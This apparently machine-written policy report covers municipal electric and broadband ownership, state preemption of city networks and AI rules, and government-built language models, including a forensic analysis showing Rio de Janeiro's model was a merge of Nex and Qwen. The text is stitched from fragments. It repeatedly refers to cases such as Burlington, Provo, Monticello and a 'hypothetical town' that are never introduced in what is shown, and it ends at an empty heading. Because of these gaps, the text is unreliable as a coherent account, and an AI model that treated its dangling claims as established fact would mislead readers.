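Winter Park, a suburb of Orlando, was unhappy with frequent power cuts under its private utility, Progress Energy Florida. The company's franchise, a 30-year contract to use the city's streets, gave the city an option to buy the local grid when the contract ended in 2001. The company resisted in court, arbitrators set a price, and 69% of voters approved the purchase in September 2003. The city took over in June 2005 after paying about $42 million. It hired a contractor to run the lines at first and has been burying them since. The purchase option was probably decisive, because the two sides argued mainly about the price.

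Boulder's franchise with Xcel Energy expired at the end of 2010, and in 2011 voters narrowly authorised a city utility, mainly because they wanted cleaner power than Xcel was offering. Xcel spent about $1 million on that campaign. The city and Xcel were in lawsuits and hearings for the next nine years over which poles, wires and substations the city could take and who would pay to separate the two systems.

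Voters backed the effort again in 2013 and 2017, but the city had spent more than $20 million and still owned no grid. Xcel had promised to cut its carbon emissions by 80% by 2030, which weakened the main reason for leaving. Boulder got some of what it wanted by threatening to leave, and in November 2020 about 53% of voters approved a settlement that gave Xcel a new 20-year franchise, with several chances for the city to leave early.

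Question 3 on Maine's November 2023 ballot would have created a public company, Pine Tree Power, to buy out Central Maine Power and Versant, which deliver nearly all of the state's electricity. Central Maine Power was unpopular after years of complaints about bills and service.

The utilities' parent companies spent about $40 million on the campaign against public ownership, close to $100 for every vote cast, while supporters spent a little over $1 million. One of those parent companies, Versant's owner Enmax, is itself owned by the city of Calgary. Opponents put the purchase price at $13.5 billion, far above supporters' estimates. About 70% of voters voted no. The money must have helped, but a plan with an unknown price and a long court fight ahead would have been hard to sell anyway.

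### Vero Beach

Vero Beach, Florida, moved from public to private power. Its city utility had about 34,000 customers, roughly 60% of whom lived outside the city limits and couldn't vote for the council that set their rates. Florida Power & Light, a large private utility serving nearby areas, charged much less, and many customers could compare their bills with those of neighbours a few streets away.

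In March 2013 almost two thirds of voters in Vero Beach, Florida, approved selling the city's electric utility to Florida Power & Light, but the sale took more than five years to complete. The city had bought long-term shares in power plants through the Florida Municipal Power Agency, and the agency's lenders and other member cities relied on its payments. Florida Power & Light eventually agreed to pay the agency more than $100 million to release the city from these obligations. The $185 million sale closed in December 2018.

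The utility was sold because it was too small to generate power cheaply and had tied itself to expensive plants, and because most of its customers had no vote and therefore little loyalty to it. To avoid a similar delay, cities that plan to share the cost of an AI model should agree in advance what a city owes when it leaves and whether it can take a copy of the model.

### Sales that few people noticed

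Other cities have sold networks without a default or a court case. In January 2023 the utility board in Alexandria, Minnesota, voted without opposition to sell its fibre network for businesses to Arvig, a private provider. The board had considered serving more of the city, but the cost of hiring staff made that financially unworkable, according to Community Networks' *Arvig Buys Business-Facing Municipal Fiber Network in Alexandria, Minnesota*.

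Houston, Missouri, sold its network about four years after construction began because connections had lagged and it lacked the resources to expand, the Houston Herald reported. Commerce, Georgia, is selling its network to Truvista, a regional company, according to Telecompetitor's *Truvista Fiber to acquire Commerce, Georgia municipal network*. Sales like these may be more typical than Burlington's scandal. The usual problem seems to be too few staff and too little scale, which can happen without misconduct.

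### Why some last

The two most successful fibre networks grew out of electric utilities, as did the newest, in Holland, Michigan. Holland's utility connected its first fibre subscribers in late 2026, after more than a decade of study and opposition from private companies, according to Community Networks' *Holland, Michigan's Long-Awaited Community Fiber Network Goes Live*. But having an electric utility was not enough to save the networks in Provo, Burlington or Alexandria. Winter Park had no utility staff when it started, so it hired a contractor. A city that hired a company to run its AI model would still need employees who understood the model well enough to supervise the company.

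Funding that allows a service time to grow also matters. Chattanooga never had to repay its grant, and its electric division could wait for the internet business to grow. Longmont had about 15 years to repay its bond. Monticello had to pay high interest out of revenue from a service that had barely opened. Paying for an AI model from taxes would avoid a default like Monticello's, but any new council could then end the project by leaving it out of the next budget.

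Voters also need to see what they are getting. In Chattanooga they can see steady internet prices, and in Winter Park they can see overhead lines disappearing. Vero Beach's customers could see that they were paying more than their neighbours. A Creole translator is politically weaker because it would mostly benefit people who read little English, some of whom can't vote, and other residents might never notice it. The city would have to publish the translator's results, such as how many letters it translated and how many errors reviewers found.

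The last condition is an existing local monopoly that the public utility can replace. Winter Park's utility could count on nearly every customer from its first day, which no fibre network can. But monopolies are valuable, and the owners in Boulder and Maine fought hard to keep theirs. Public electricity is therefore harder to start than public broadband, but fairly easy to sustain because it doesn't have to keep winning customers as broadband does.

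No company is likely to spend $40 million to stop a city AI model, because the model would not take over a monopoly or have captive customers. Before any household signed up for Chattanooga's fibre, EPB was certain to use it for its own electric grid. Boston's translator could likewise start with the notices and letters that the city already has to translate.

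## The legal record: state limits on municipal broadband and the preemption of AI rules

A city can run a fibre network, an electric utility or an AI model only if its state allows it. The US Constitution does not mention cities, and in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907) the Supreme Court described them as agencies that a state may create, reshape or abolish. Pennsylvania had merged the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh although most of Allegheny's voters opposed it, and the Court held that the Constitution did not prevent the merger.

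States grant powers to cities in two main ways. Under Dillon's rule, named after a nineteenth-century Iowa judge, a city has only the powers that the state expressly gives it and those that necessarily follow from them. Under home rule, a city can manage its own affairs except where state law forbids it.

Boston has home rule, but under the Massachusetts constitution it can't impose a tax, borrow money or write general rules for dealings between private parties unless state law permits it. The city could therefore probably build a Creole translator with its ordinary budget without the state's permission, but it would probably need the legislature's help to regulate the AI products that companies sell to its residents.

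### How states restrict city networks

State preemption laws bar or restrict what local governments may do. Legislatures that restrict municipal broadband have mostly set conditions on it rather than banning it outright. Local Solutions Support Center's *Barriers to Municipal Broadband* describes these conditions as often amounting to a ban in practice. Most of the examples below come from Gonsalves's *The State of State Preemption*, a list published by the campaign group Community Networks.

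| Limit | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Local governments may not offer the service | Nebraska, except for public power suppliers |
| Population cap | Only small places may offer it | Nevada bars cities of 25,000 or more people |
| Compulsory referendum | Voters must approve the network first | Louisiana, North Carolina |
| First refusal | Private companies get the chance to provide the service instead | Pennsylvania gives the local telephone company two months to accept |
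| Territorial limit | The city may not serve its neighbours | Tennessee allows only cities with electric utilities, and only in their service areas |
| Profitability test | The city must plan to cover its costs by a deadline | Florida allows four years, including debt payments |
| Ban on cross-subsidy | Other city money may not support the network | Alabama bars local taxes and other funds for start-up costs |
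| Imputed costs | The city must count costs that only a private company would pay | South Carolina, Wisconsin |
| Wholesale only | The city may build a network but not sell directly to households | Utah |

Imputed costs, which critics call phantom costs, are the least obvious of these. In the hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, a city network that serves everyone breaks even at $40 a month. If the law makes the city add $15 for taxes it doesn't owe and for the higher interest a private company would pay, the city has to charge $55 and collects a surplus of $1.8 million a year. Taxpayers lose nothing, but residents pay more than the service costs, and a private competitor has more room to raise its own price.

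There is no agreed way to calculate these costs, so a rival can always sue over the figure. Even a failed lawsuit can delay a city for a year, as one did in Monticello, so a vague rule can have much of the effect of a ban.

### The Supreme Court and the Federal Communications Commission

In 1996 Congress prohibited states from barring "any entity" from providing telecommunications services. The next year Missouri barred its cities from offering most such services. The cities argued that "any entity" included them, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, declined to override the state. The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004).

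The Court ruled for Missouri by eight votes to one. Justice David Souter reasoned that even if the 1996 law protected cities, striking down a state ban would not give a city money or authority that its state had never granted. Cities with broad home rule could then offer service, but cities under Dillon's rule still could not. And a state that had once let its cities sell telephone service could never withdraw that permission.

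Souter doubted that Congress wanted such uneven results. He applied a rule that Congress must speak plainly before federal law can interfere between a state and its local governments, and found that "any entity" was not plain enough. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress knew cities ran utilities and had chosen words that covered them.

Ten years later, Chattanooga's electric utility and the city of Wilson, North Carolina, asked the FCC to preempt their states' limits on municipal broadband. Tennessee barred the utility from selling internet service outside its electric territory, although neighbouring communities wanted it. North Carolina's 2011 law, passed after Wilson built its Greenlight network, let the city keep running the network but only within its own county.

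The FCC sided with the two cities in February 2015 by three votes to two. It relied on a different part of the 1996 law, which directs it to encourage broadband and remove barriers to investment. The commission accepted that a state could bar its cities from offering broadband altogether. But it argued that a state that allowed municipal broadband could not then restrict it to protect private companies, because that was communications policy rather than a decision about how the state organised its government. Awkwardly, this meant a state could have avoided federal interference by banning municipal broadband completely instead of restricting it.

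In *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016), a federal appeals court reversed the FCC's order. It held that a state deciding how far a city utility may extend its service is dividing power between itself and its subdivisions. Under *Nixon*, only a clear statement from Congress could take that decision away from the state, and the passage about removing barriers contained none. The FCC did not appeal.

The ruling left Wilson with no legal right to sell service in Pinetops, a nearby town of about 1,300 people where it had extended its fibre after the FCC's order. The city planned to disconnect the town, then offered free service for a time because North Carolina's restrictions apply only to networks that charge a fee. In 2017 the legislature let Wilson continue until another company brought fibre to Pinetops. Wilson's taxpayers had little to gain from the original limit, since extra customers help pay for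 the existing network.

Congress could still override the state limits with a more explicit law. President Biden's 2021 infrastructure plan proposed lifting the barriers, according to Gonsalves, but the final law only required states that used its broadband money to ensure that cities, cooperatives and other non-traditional providers could take part. States kept their restrictions and still received their shares of the money.

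### Why the count is now 16

Community Networks counted 19 states with significant restrictions in March 2020, and its *The State of State Preemption* later reported that the number had fallen to 17. The difference was Arkansas and Washington, which loosened their laws in 2021, when the pandemic had moved work and school online. Arkansas had mostly confined city networks to places with their own electric utilities, and Washington had confined some of its public utility districts to wholesale service. Minnesota, which had required a supermajority vote, followed in May 2024, leaving 16 states.

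Colorado also repealed its law in May 2023, after more than 120 communities had held the local vote it required and opted out. The repeal did not change the count, because the law firm behind the count had already dropped Colorado by 2019. BroadbandNow's *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* (2019) reports that the firm did so because it considered the vote a "mere annoyance". That description seems too mild for Longmont, where the requirement caused a two-year delay.

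BroadbandNow, a website for comparing internet providers, used to count many more states because it included any law that made city networks harder to build. In 2019 it counted 25, after removing California. Massachusetts was on the list because only towns without good service could get certain state grants, although the state had awarded $20.2 million to more than 20 municipal networks. Oregon was listed because of a law about a state-run network. Community Networks' *Preemption Detente* objected that this broad definition inflated the count.

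The two trackers have since converged. BroadbandNow changed its method, and its *Municipal Broadband Is Restricted In 18 States Across The U.S. In 2021* (2021) put the milder laws in a separate group of five. A later BroadbandNow count, listed by state in Telecompetitor's *Broadband Laws*, has 17 states with restrictive laws and four with milder ones. The 17 are the 16 states that Gonsalves names, plus Minnesota.

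Trackers can still disagree about what a law means. Campus Technology's *Laws Prohibit or Restrict Municipal Broadband Networks in 20-Plus States* (2016) cites a report from the Education Commission of the States that lists Missouri among five states with outright prohibitions, and BroadbandNow also called Missouri's law a ban. Gonsalves points out that Missouri exempts "Internet-type" services and that North Kansas City gives its residents free fibre. Gonsalves is surely right about the practical effect, since Houston, Missouri, built and sold its own network.

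Community Networks last revised the full list in October 2024, so 16 states is the latest count, but it has not been confirmed for 2026. The laws also differ considerably. Tennessee is one of the 16, yet Chattanooga has a municipal network and Knoxville is building what will be the largest in the country.

These repeals run against the general direction of state law. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2025) at Temple University, working with the National League of Cities, tracked more than ten subjects on which states override local governments. The average state overrode them on three of these subjects in 2019 and four in 2024. The number of states doing so fell only for municipal broadband and elections.

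### Whether the laws protect taxpayers

Researchers have measured the effects of these laws less often than campaigners on either side suggest. Whitacre and Gallardo's *State broadband policy* (2020) compared American counties over several years and found that state restrictions on municipal and cooperative networks reduced the availability of broadband in rural areas. According to Gonsalves, no city in North Carolina has started a new network since the state's 2011 law. The main evidence on prices is a simulation by the economist Wilson, in which a national ban left consumers worse off. Researchers could test the effect on prices better by comparing Arkansas and Washington, which repealed their laws, with similar states that kept theirs.

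Defenders argue that the laws protect taxpayers, and the financial record gives them some support. Few of the networks that Yoo and colleagues studied were on track to repay their debts on time, and several cities resorted to public money. Defenders also argue that a city competes unfairly when it pays no income tax, borrows cheaply and controls the streets and sometimes the poles that its rivals need. Imputed costs are meant to cancel the tax and borrowing advantages.

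The individual limits have a mixed record as protection:

- Tennessee's rule that only cities with electric utilities may enter looks sensible, since such cities owned all the stronger networks in that study.
- Florida's four-year test is probably too easy to pass on paper. Monticello's forecast showed the network covering its running costs by its fourth year, with no principal yet due, and the network defaulted in its fifth. Florida adopted its rule in 2005, and Dunnellon still built a network there that it later sold at a loss.
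- Referendums don't screen out bad plans, since Monticello's voters strongly backed theirs.
- Utah's wholesale rule may have made things worse, since both Utah networks in the study did badly.
- Alabama's ban on using other funds for start-up costs would probably have prevented Chattanooga's network, which depended on the electric utility's money.

Pennsylvania's first refusal rule has more merit than its critics allow, because a telephone company that accepts must deliver the requested speed within 14 months. In Monticello, a rule like that might have got residents the upgrade they wanted without a default. But in Pennsylvania, a city can't object that the private service is expensive or unreliable, and once the company has delivered, it no longer faces the threat of competition from the city.

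A city could lose public money under any of these rules if nobody checked its accounts. Burlington's officials ignored the repayment rule in their network's licence. Separate published accounts and an outside auditor who reports to the state would have protected Burlington's residents better than a referendum or a territorial limit, without stopping Chattanooga.

### Regulating AI and owning it

A city could lose most of its power to regulate what AI companies build or sell and still be free to run its own model. A government that chooses a model for its own letters is acting as an owner or customer rather than a regulator.

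Courts have previously distinguished between a state regulating others and managing its own project. For the clean-up of Boston Harbor, a Massachusetts agency required contractors to accept an agreement with the building unions. The contractors argued that federal labour law preempted this requirement. In 1993 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the agency because it was managing its own construction project much as a private owner might.

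The protection has limits. In 1986 the Court struck down a Wisconsin law against buying from companies that repeatedly broke labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish those companies. By the same reasoning, Boston could require a translation vendor to report its error rate, but if Congress had taken over the regulation of AI, the city would have a weaker legal case for refusing to buy anything from a company whose chatbot had caused problems elsewhere.

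Some states already treat regulation and ownership separately. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, stops cities from writing their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, overrides local ordinances on the use of AI systems. It seems aimed at local regulation of businesses, but read literally, it might also cover a council's rules for its own model.

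### The December 2025 executive order

Congress tried and failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. President Trump then issued an executive order, published in December (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order works through lawsuits, money and federal agencies.

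Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to alter truthful answers. The FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, were to consider federal standards or policies that would displace state ones.

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, a $42 billion fund created by the 2021 infrastructure law. About $21 billion remained after the states submitted their construction plans, roughly $400 million for the average state. The order bars a state with a law on the commerce secretary's list from using its share for anything except building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also tells agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other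 grants. The federal government was proposing to use the programme to make states drop their AI laws, though it had not used it to make them lift their limits on city networks.

The threat has mostly caused delay. The guidance was due on 11 March 2026, but the responsible agency postponed it to review the comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September the agency opened a new round of construction grants and put off other uses of the money, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). At the end of that month a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

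In the order, Trump asked two advisers to draft legislation that would override state AI laws, but told them to exempt state governments' procurement and use of AI. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no such exemption, so a state that required its vendors to disclose training data could end up on the list. A state that only paid for a public model would be much safer, because it would not be restricting any private company.

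### Bills in Congress

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, recommends that states not regulate AI development. It also recommends that Congress not preempt any requirements that govern a state's own use of AI, whether the state buys the system or uses it to provide services such as law enforcement and public education. The framework would bar the federal government from pressing AI companies to change their models' answers for partisan reasons, but this would not prevent a government from changing the answers of a model it owns.

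In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. As McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, the draft would bar any state "or political subdivision", which includes cities, from enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model". It would not block laws on the deployment or use of AI, or general laws on matters such as fraud and employment. The ban would last three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

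The draft's wording could cause trouble for a city that modifies a model. Hosting an unchanged open-weight model is clearly use, but post-training is arguably development. A council ordinance that specified which Creole texts staff should train on, or required tests before each new version, might therefore count as a law that regulates development. The sponsors were probably thinking of rules for private companies, and a court could use the Boston Harbor distinction to limit preemption to those rules. It would be simpler for Congress to exempt models that governments develop for themselves.

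Missouri's cities lost in *Nixon* because the Court required a federal law to use plain words to override the state's limits on them. If a state wanted its cities to build AI models, the same requirement would help the cities by making a court reluctant to read a vague federal law as stopping them.

Later proposals focus on the largest developers. In July, Obernolte and five original cosponsors, including Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, but they had not published its text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).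 Neither bill seems likely to affect a city with a translation model, though the Senate bill's effect depends on how it defines a state AI law.

### Would a state restrict city AI models?

No state seems to have barred its cities from running their own AI models. That is only mildly reassuring, because states often passed their broadband laws after a city had shown it could compete. Louisiana tightened its restrictions after Lafayette launched its network, and North Carolina passed its law three years after Wilson's network opened.

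Companies that sell software and translation to local governments would gain most from a state limit on city-run AI models. A city that runs its own model stops paying them, and other cities might copy it. The largest AI developers have less reason to care, because one city's business is tiny beside their total revenue and those with cloud divisions can still rent the city computers. A cable company could lose much of its income in a town to a single municipal network, which helps explain why the industry fought municipal broadband so hard in state legislatures.

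Legislators might have better reasons to act, such as worries that small cities will handle residents' data carelessly or that a council will tilt a model's answers before an election. Security standards and compulsory testing would deal with those worries without a ban.

State broadband rules would suit a city's AI translator badly. A free service has no revenue, so it would fail any profitability test, although a law like North Carolina's, which covers only services that charge a fee, would not apply to it. A referendum would leave the decision to voters who mostly don't need the service. Under a first refusal rule like Pennsylvania's, a vendor could promise Creole translation, and the city would have to accept the offer without checking the translation's quality.

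A territorial limit would do the most damage. Brockton, south of Boston, also has a large Cape Verdean population, and copying the model for Brockton would cost almost nothing. Cities that hope to pool money and staff would do well to seek a state law that lets them share models before any vendor has lost a contract.

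## Models that governments have built

No American state has yet had to decide whether to restrict a city's AI model, but governments elsewhere have already built their own. Two Swiss federal universities and a public supercomputing centre in Barcelona trained theirs from scratch, and the Netherlands put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a Dutch model also trained from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION project first trained its own models and later switched to fine-tuning existing ones. The city of Rio de Janeiro released a model in June 2026 that turned out to be a blend of two Chinese models.

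### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland's two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The name is Latin for "open". According to EPFL's release page, *Apertus*, anyone can access the whole development process, including the training data and recipes. The model is available with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use.

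The Hugging Face model-sharing site's page for Swiss AI's larger model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, links to scripts that rebuild the training data and to copies of the model saved partway through training. A newspaper that suspects the model was trained on its archive can check, but nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Alibaba's models.

The developers also limited what they trained on. The Swiss AI Initiative's home page for *Apertus* lists three rules: respect opt-outs, remove personal information and prevent memorisation. Website owners can opt out by posting a small file that tells automated collectors to stay away. The Swiss team also dropped pages collected before the owner objected. To prevent memorisation, it left a small share of the words in each passage out of the error calculation, so training never rewarded the model for reproducing a long passage exactly.

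The remaining data came to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of it was not English (Swisscom, 2025). The developers trained the larger model on 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips in CSCS's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Swisscom, a majority state-owned telephone company, was among the first to host the model.

Apertus performed respectably but well short of the leading models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the 70-billion-parameter version usually scored below Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and OLMo-2-32B on knowledge and reasoning. Winkler's review for the German site Heise, *Apertus tested*, also found that it could not catch up with the leading models. When Apertus was released, Qwen2.5 was a year old and Llama 3.3 nine months old, so it started about a year behind open-weight models of its own size and further behind the best private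 ones.

Openness doesn't fully explain the gap. OLMo 2 comes from an American nonprofit that also publishes its training data, and the version that beat Apertus has less than half as many parameters.

Apertus did better on the languages that private companies neglect. It consistently beat Llama-3.3-70B at translating between German and six varieties of Romansh, a Swiss national language with tens of thousands of speakers, about as many as Cape Verdean Creole has in greater Boston. Llama is fairly easy to beat at Romansh, and a comparison with the best private models would be more informative, but this is the best evidence that a public model can serve a small language community better than a widely used free one.

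The universities and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 as an improvement on the first model, not a replacement. CSCS (2026) reports that it can take in images and audio and is better at reasoning, following instructions and using software tools. The announcement contains no benchmark scores. Private models improved a great deal in the ten months between the two releases, so the capability lag has probably not shrunk. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, doesn't regard this as a failure, because Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about offering a model that organisations can inspect and trust.

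The canton of Ticino runs an in-house translation service on Apertus, so officials can translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses a locally hosted copy to prepare local political news for its newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the starting points for a family of medical models. These examples come from CSCS, which gives no user numbers and has reason to pick the best cases.

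### Spain's ALIA

Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, promised a national language model in February 2024. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research body, trained the model, called ALIA, on MareNostrum 5, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers. The main version of ALIA has 40 billion parameters, a little over half as many as the larger Apertus model, and the centre has published its weights.

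Spain has an unusually good reason to want a public model because some of its regional governments have to work in Catalan, Basque or Galician, which are official alongside Spanish in their own regions. Training a model on Spanish also helps it a lot with Catalan and Galician, which are closely related to Spanish. Basque is unrelated to any other living language and has far less text online, so extra public effort would probably make the most difference there.

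In January 2025 the government announced that ALIA would be used in an internal chatbot to speed up work at the tax agency and in a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure early. It is unclear how far either went beyond a trial. The centre first published a base model without post-training, so an agency could not have used it without further work. ALIA probably trails private models by at least as much as Apertus does, since it is smaller than Apertus and its developers also had far less money than a private laboratory.

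ALIA's cost is also unclear. The MareNostrum 5 supercomputer cost about €150 million to buy, half of it from the European Union, but scientists across Europe share the machine and ALIA used only part of its time. Public projects that run on shared supercomputers often look cheap because the government has already paid for the machine and the developers aren't charged for delaying other research.

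### What Rio announced

IplanRio, Rio de Janeiro's own IT company, presented Rio 3 Open, a family of six free models, on 2 April 2026. The company's president, João Carabetta, said he wanted Rio to develop its own AI "without depending on foreign platforms" (Rio de Janeiro City Hall, 2026). The city also pointed out that users could run the models in Brazil without sending data abroad.

The company did not hide the models' foreign origin. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a post on a Brazilian programming blog, Carabetta told the trade site Mobile Time that his team had modified Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The city planned to use the models to spot suspicious activity on security cameras, analyse financial documents, make images and videos, and answer residents' questions.

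In June the company released a more ambitious model, Rio 3.5 Open 397B. It has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each word, because it picks a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts, at a time. IplanRIO's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, the original description, survives because someone else reposted it. It calls the model "frontier-class", says that the company post-trained it from Qwen 3.5, and claims some of the best results of any open model in programming, mathematics and science.

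Rio's published scores were less impressive than the description. It beat the original Qwen on several tests but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test (94.6 against 94.9) and clearly lower on a video understanding test (81.6 against 84.7).

### How Nex-AGI tested the weights

On 14 June Nex-AGI, a laboratory linked to the Shanghai Innovation Institute, posted a complaint titled *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026). The laboratory argued that Rio's weights were about 60% its own Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen, and said it had found no evidence of any training by the city.

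Model merging combines the weights of two finished models, most simply by taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights. Both models need the same architecture so that each weight has a counterpart, and merging works best when they also share an ancestor. These two did, because Nex-AGI had made its model by post-training Qwen.

If the city merged the models, then for some fraction *a*:

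Rio = *a* × Nex + (1 − *a*) × Qwen

Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives:

Rio − Qwen = *a* × (Nex − Qwen)

The change from Qwen to Rio must be a scaled-down copy of the change from Qwen to Nex. Anyone with the three files can check this. In the invented three-weight example below, Model A is a merge, and Model B is what someone might get by training Qwen independently.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
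|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Nex | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| Nex − Qwen | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Model A | 0.56 | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Model A − Qwen | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Model B | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Model B − Qwen | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

We estimate *a* by multiplying each of the model's changes by Nex's change to the same weight, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of Nex's squared changes. For Model A this is 0.0135 ÷ 0.0225, or 0.6. For Model B the products cancel out, so the estimate is 0.

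The cosine between the two sets of changes also measures how well the formula fits. It is 1 if one set is an exact scaled copy of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. Model A has a cosine of 1 and Model B a cosine of 0. With only three weights, a high cosine could easily be luck. But in a block of a million weights, two unrelated sets of changes would typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero.

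Nex-AGI ran this test on every block of weights in all 60 layers. AkitaOnRails gives the results for four kinds of component. The last column, calculated from the cosine, is the share of the squared change from Qwen that a blend does not account for.

| Component | Fitted *a* | Cosine | Not explained by a blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.571 | 0.993 | 1.4% |
| Output layer, which chooses the next word | 0.574 | 0.991 | 1.8% |
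| Attention, which relates words to each other | about 0.585 | 0.986 | 2.8% |
| Linear attention, a cheaper variant | about 0.586 | 0.984 | 3.2% |

Independent training is very unlikely to have produced these figures. Two teams that post-train the same model might push some weights in similar directions, particularly if they use similar data, but one team's changes would not be nearly the same fraction of the other's throughout the model.

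The fitted share is 57% to 59%, though, so Nex-AGI's 60% is rounded up. The cosine is also below 1, the value for an exact merge. That difference could come from storing the weights with few digits or from a small amount of further training. The test shows that the file was almost entirely a merge, but it can't quite rule out that the city did some training too.

Because Nex is itself a modified Qwen, the formula also means that Rio is Qwen with a little under 60% of Nex-AGI's changes applied. Applying only some of the changes can be useful, since it sometimes keeps abilities that post-training has damaged, but it adds nothing that the two models did not already contain.

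### The 120 questions

Nex-AGI also removed the city's system prompt (standing instructions that a user doesn't see), which told the model that it was Rio, and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model named Nex in 95 answers (79%) and never named Rio. Some answers repeated Nex-AGI's description of its own background.

This is much weaker evidence than the weights. Models often give the wrong name because their training data includes text that other models wrote. But any official could have run this test in an afternoon, without knowing any mathematics, before the city announced the model as its own.

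Nex-AGI had a stake in the result, and AkitaOnRails did not repeat the weight analysis. Its author's computer has 128 gigabytes of memory, too little to run a model of this size comfortably. He did test the two ingredients on a programming task, where Nex scored 83 out of 100 and Qwen scored 42. If that gap is typical, Nex-AGI's post-training probably accounts for most of Rio's advantage over Qwen in programming, and anyone who wanted a good programming model would have done better to download Nex than Rio.

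### The city's reply

The city company quickly conceded the main point, changing the model's description about an hour after the complaint, according to AkitaOnRails. The corrected page, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, credits both Nex and Qwen and apologises. According to the page, the company merged the two models and then refined the result by on-policy distillation, but uploaded the unrefined merged version by mistake. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes its own answers and a stronger model scores them, so training concentrates on the mistakes the trained model makes.

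IplanRio gave a similar account to Gonçalves (2026) in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*. It described the fault as an operational error during publication and defended merging as efficient and fiscally responsible, because it gave the city good results for little computing. That is a good defence, since a city that gets a strong model almost for free has served its taxpayers well, and neither Nex-AGI's licence nor Alibaba's forbids merging. The company would have had little to apologise for if it had described the model as a merge from the start.

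The wrong-file explanation is harder to assess. A company with a finished model could have replaced the files within days. The company removed the 97 weight files and the benchmark chart, and the corrected page no longer claims any scores, but on 20 June the page still said the right model would be uploaded "as soon as possible". Nex-AGI also says it questioned the model the city had deployed, not a downloaded copy. If so, the merged version was in service too, unless the distilled one also identifies itself as Nex.

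It is unclear whether the city ever published the distilled model, and no official inquiry seems to have followed. Even the corrected page omits the name of the "stronger model" that graded the answers. The omission matters because some private developers forbid customers to train competing models on their output.

The missing credit also raised a licensing problem. Nex and Qwen both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute a model but requires them to include the licence, keep existing credits and mark changed files. The city released the blend under the MIT licence, which is shorter and looser, and credited only Qwen and a reasoning method. AkitaOnRails, whose author is not a lawyer, argues that the city could apply the MIT licence to its own additions but still had to follow the Apache terms for the models it blended.

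A user on Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about Nex-AGI, saying that the laboratory's page for Nex mentioned Qwen only two thirds of the way down and did not compare the two models. Nex-AGI replied that it had not meant to hide anything, and posted the comparison.

### Who caught the mistake

IplanRio has plenty of formal oversight. Its *Carta Anual de Políticas Públicas e Governança Corporativa* (2025) describes a five-member board that includes an elected employee, and a three-member audit council that the city's comptroller nominates. In 2025 the company was following up on the comptroller's audits of its accounts, deposits, stock control and equipment security, which would not normally reveal where a model's weights came from.

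A foreign competitor found the problem with Rio's model only because the city had published the weights. The public knew within days, whereas Burlington residents did not learn for more than a year that officials had moved public money into the fibre network. If a city hosts a private copy of its model, outsiders can't inspect it, so the city would need to pay someone independent to do so.

Publishing the merged model also made the mistake permanent, because the city can't withdraw copies already downloaded. The corrected page recorded 190,694 downloads in a month, though many were probably automated, and other people have reposted the files. One repost, tarruda's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, is a compressed version that credits both laboratories because of the confusion over credit.

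The failure resembles what Konisky and Teodoro found in water systems, where public operators did worst at testing and reporting. The city company seems to have been able to assemble a good model, but it did not properly check the files or describe them honestly.

### Conflicting accounts of the money

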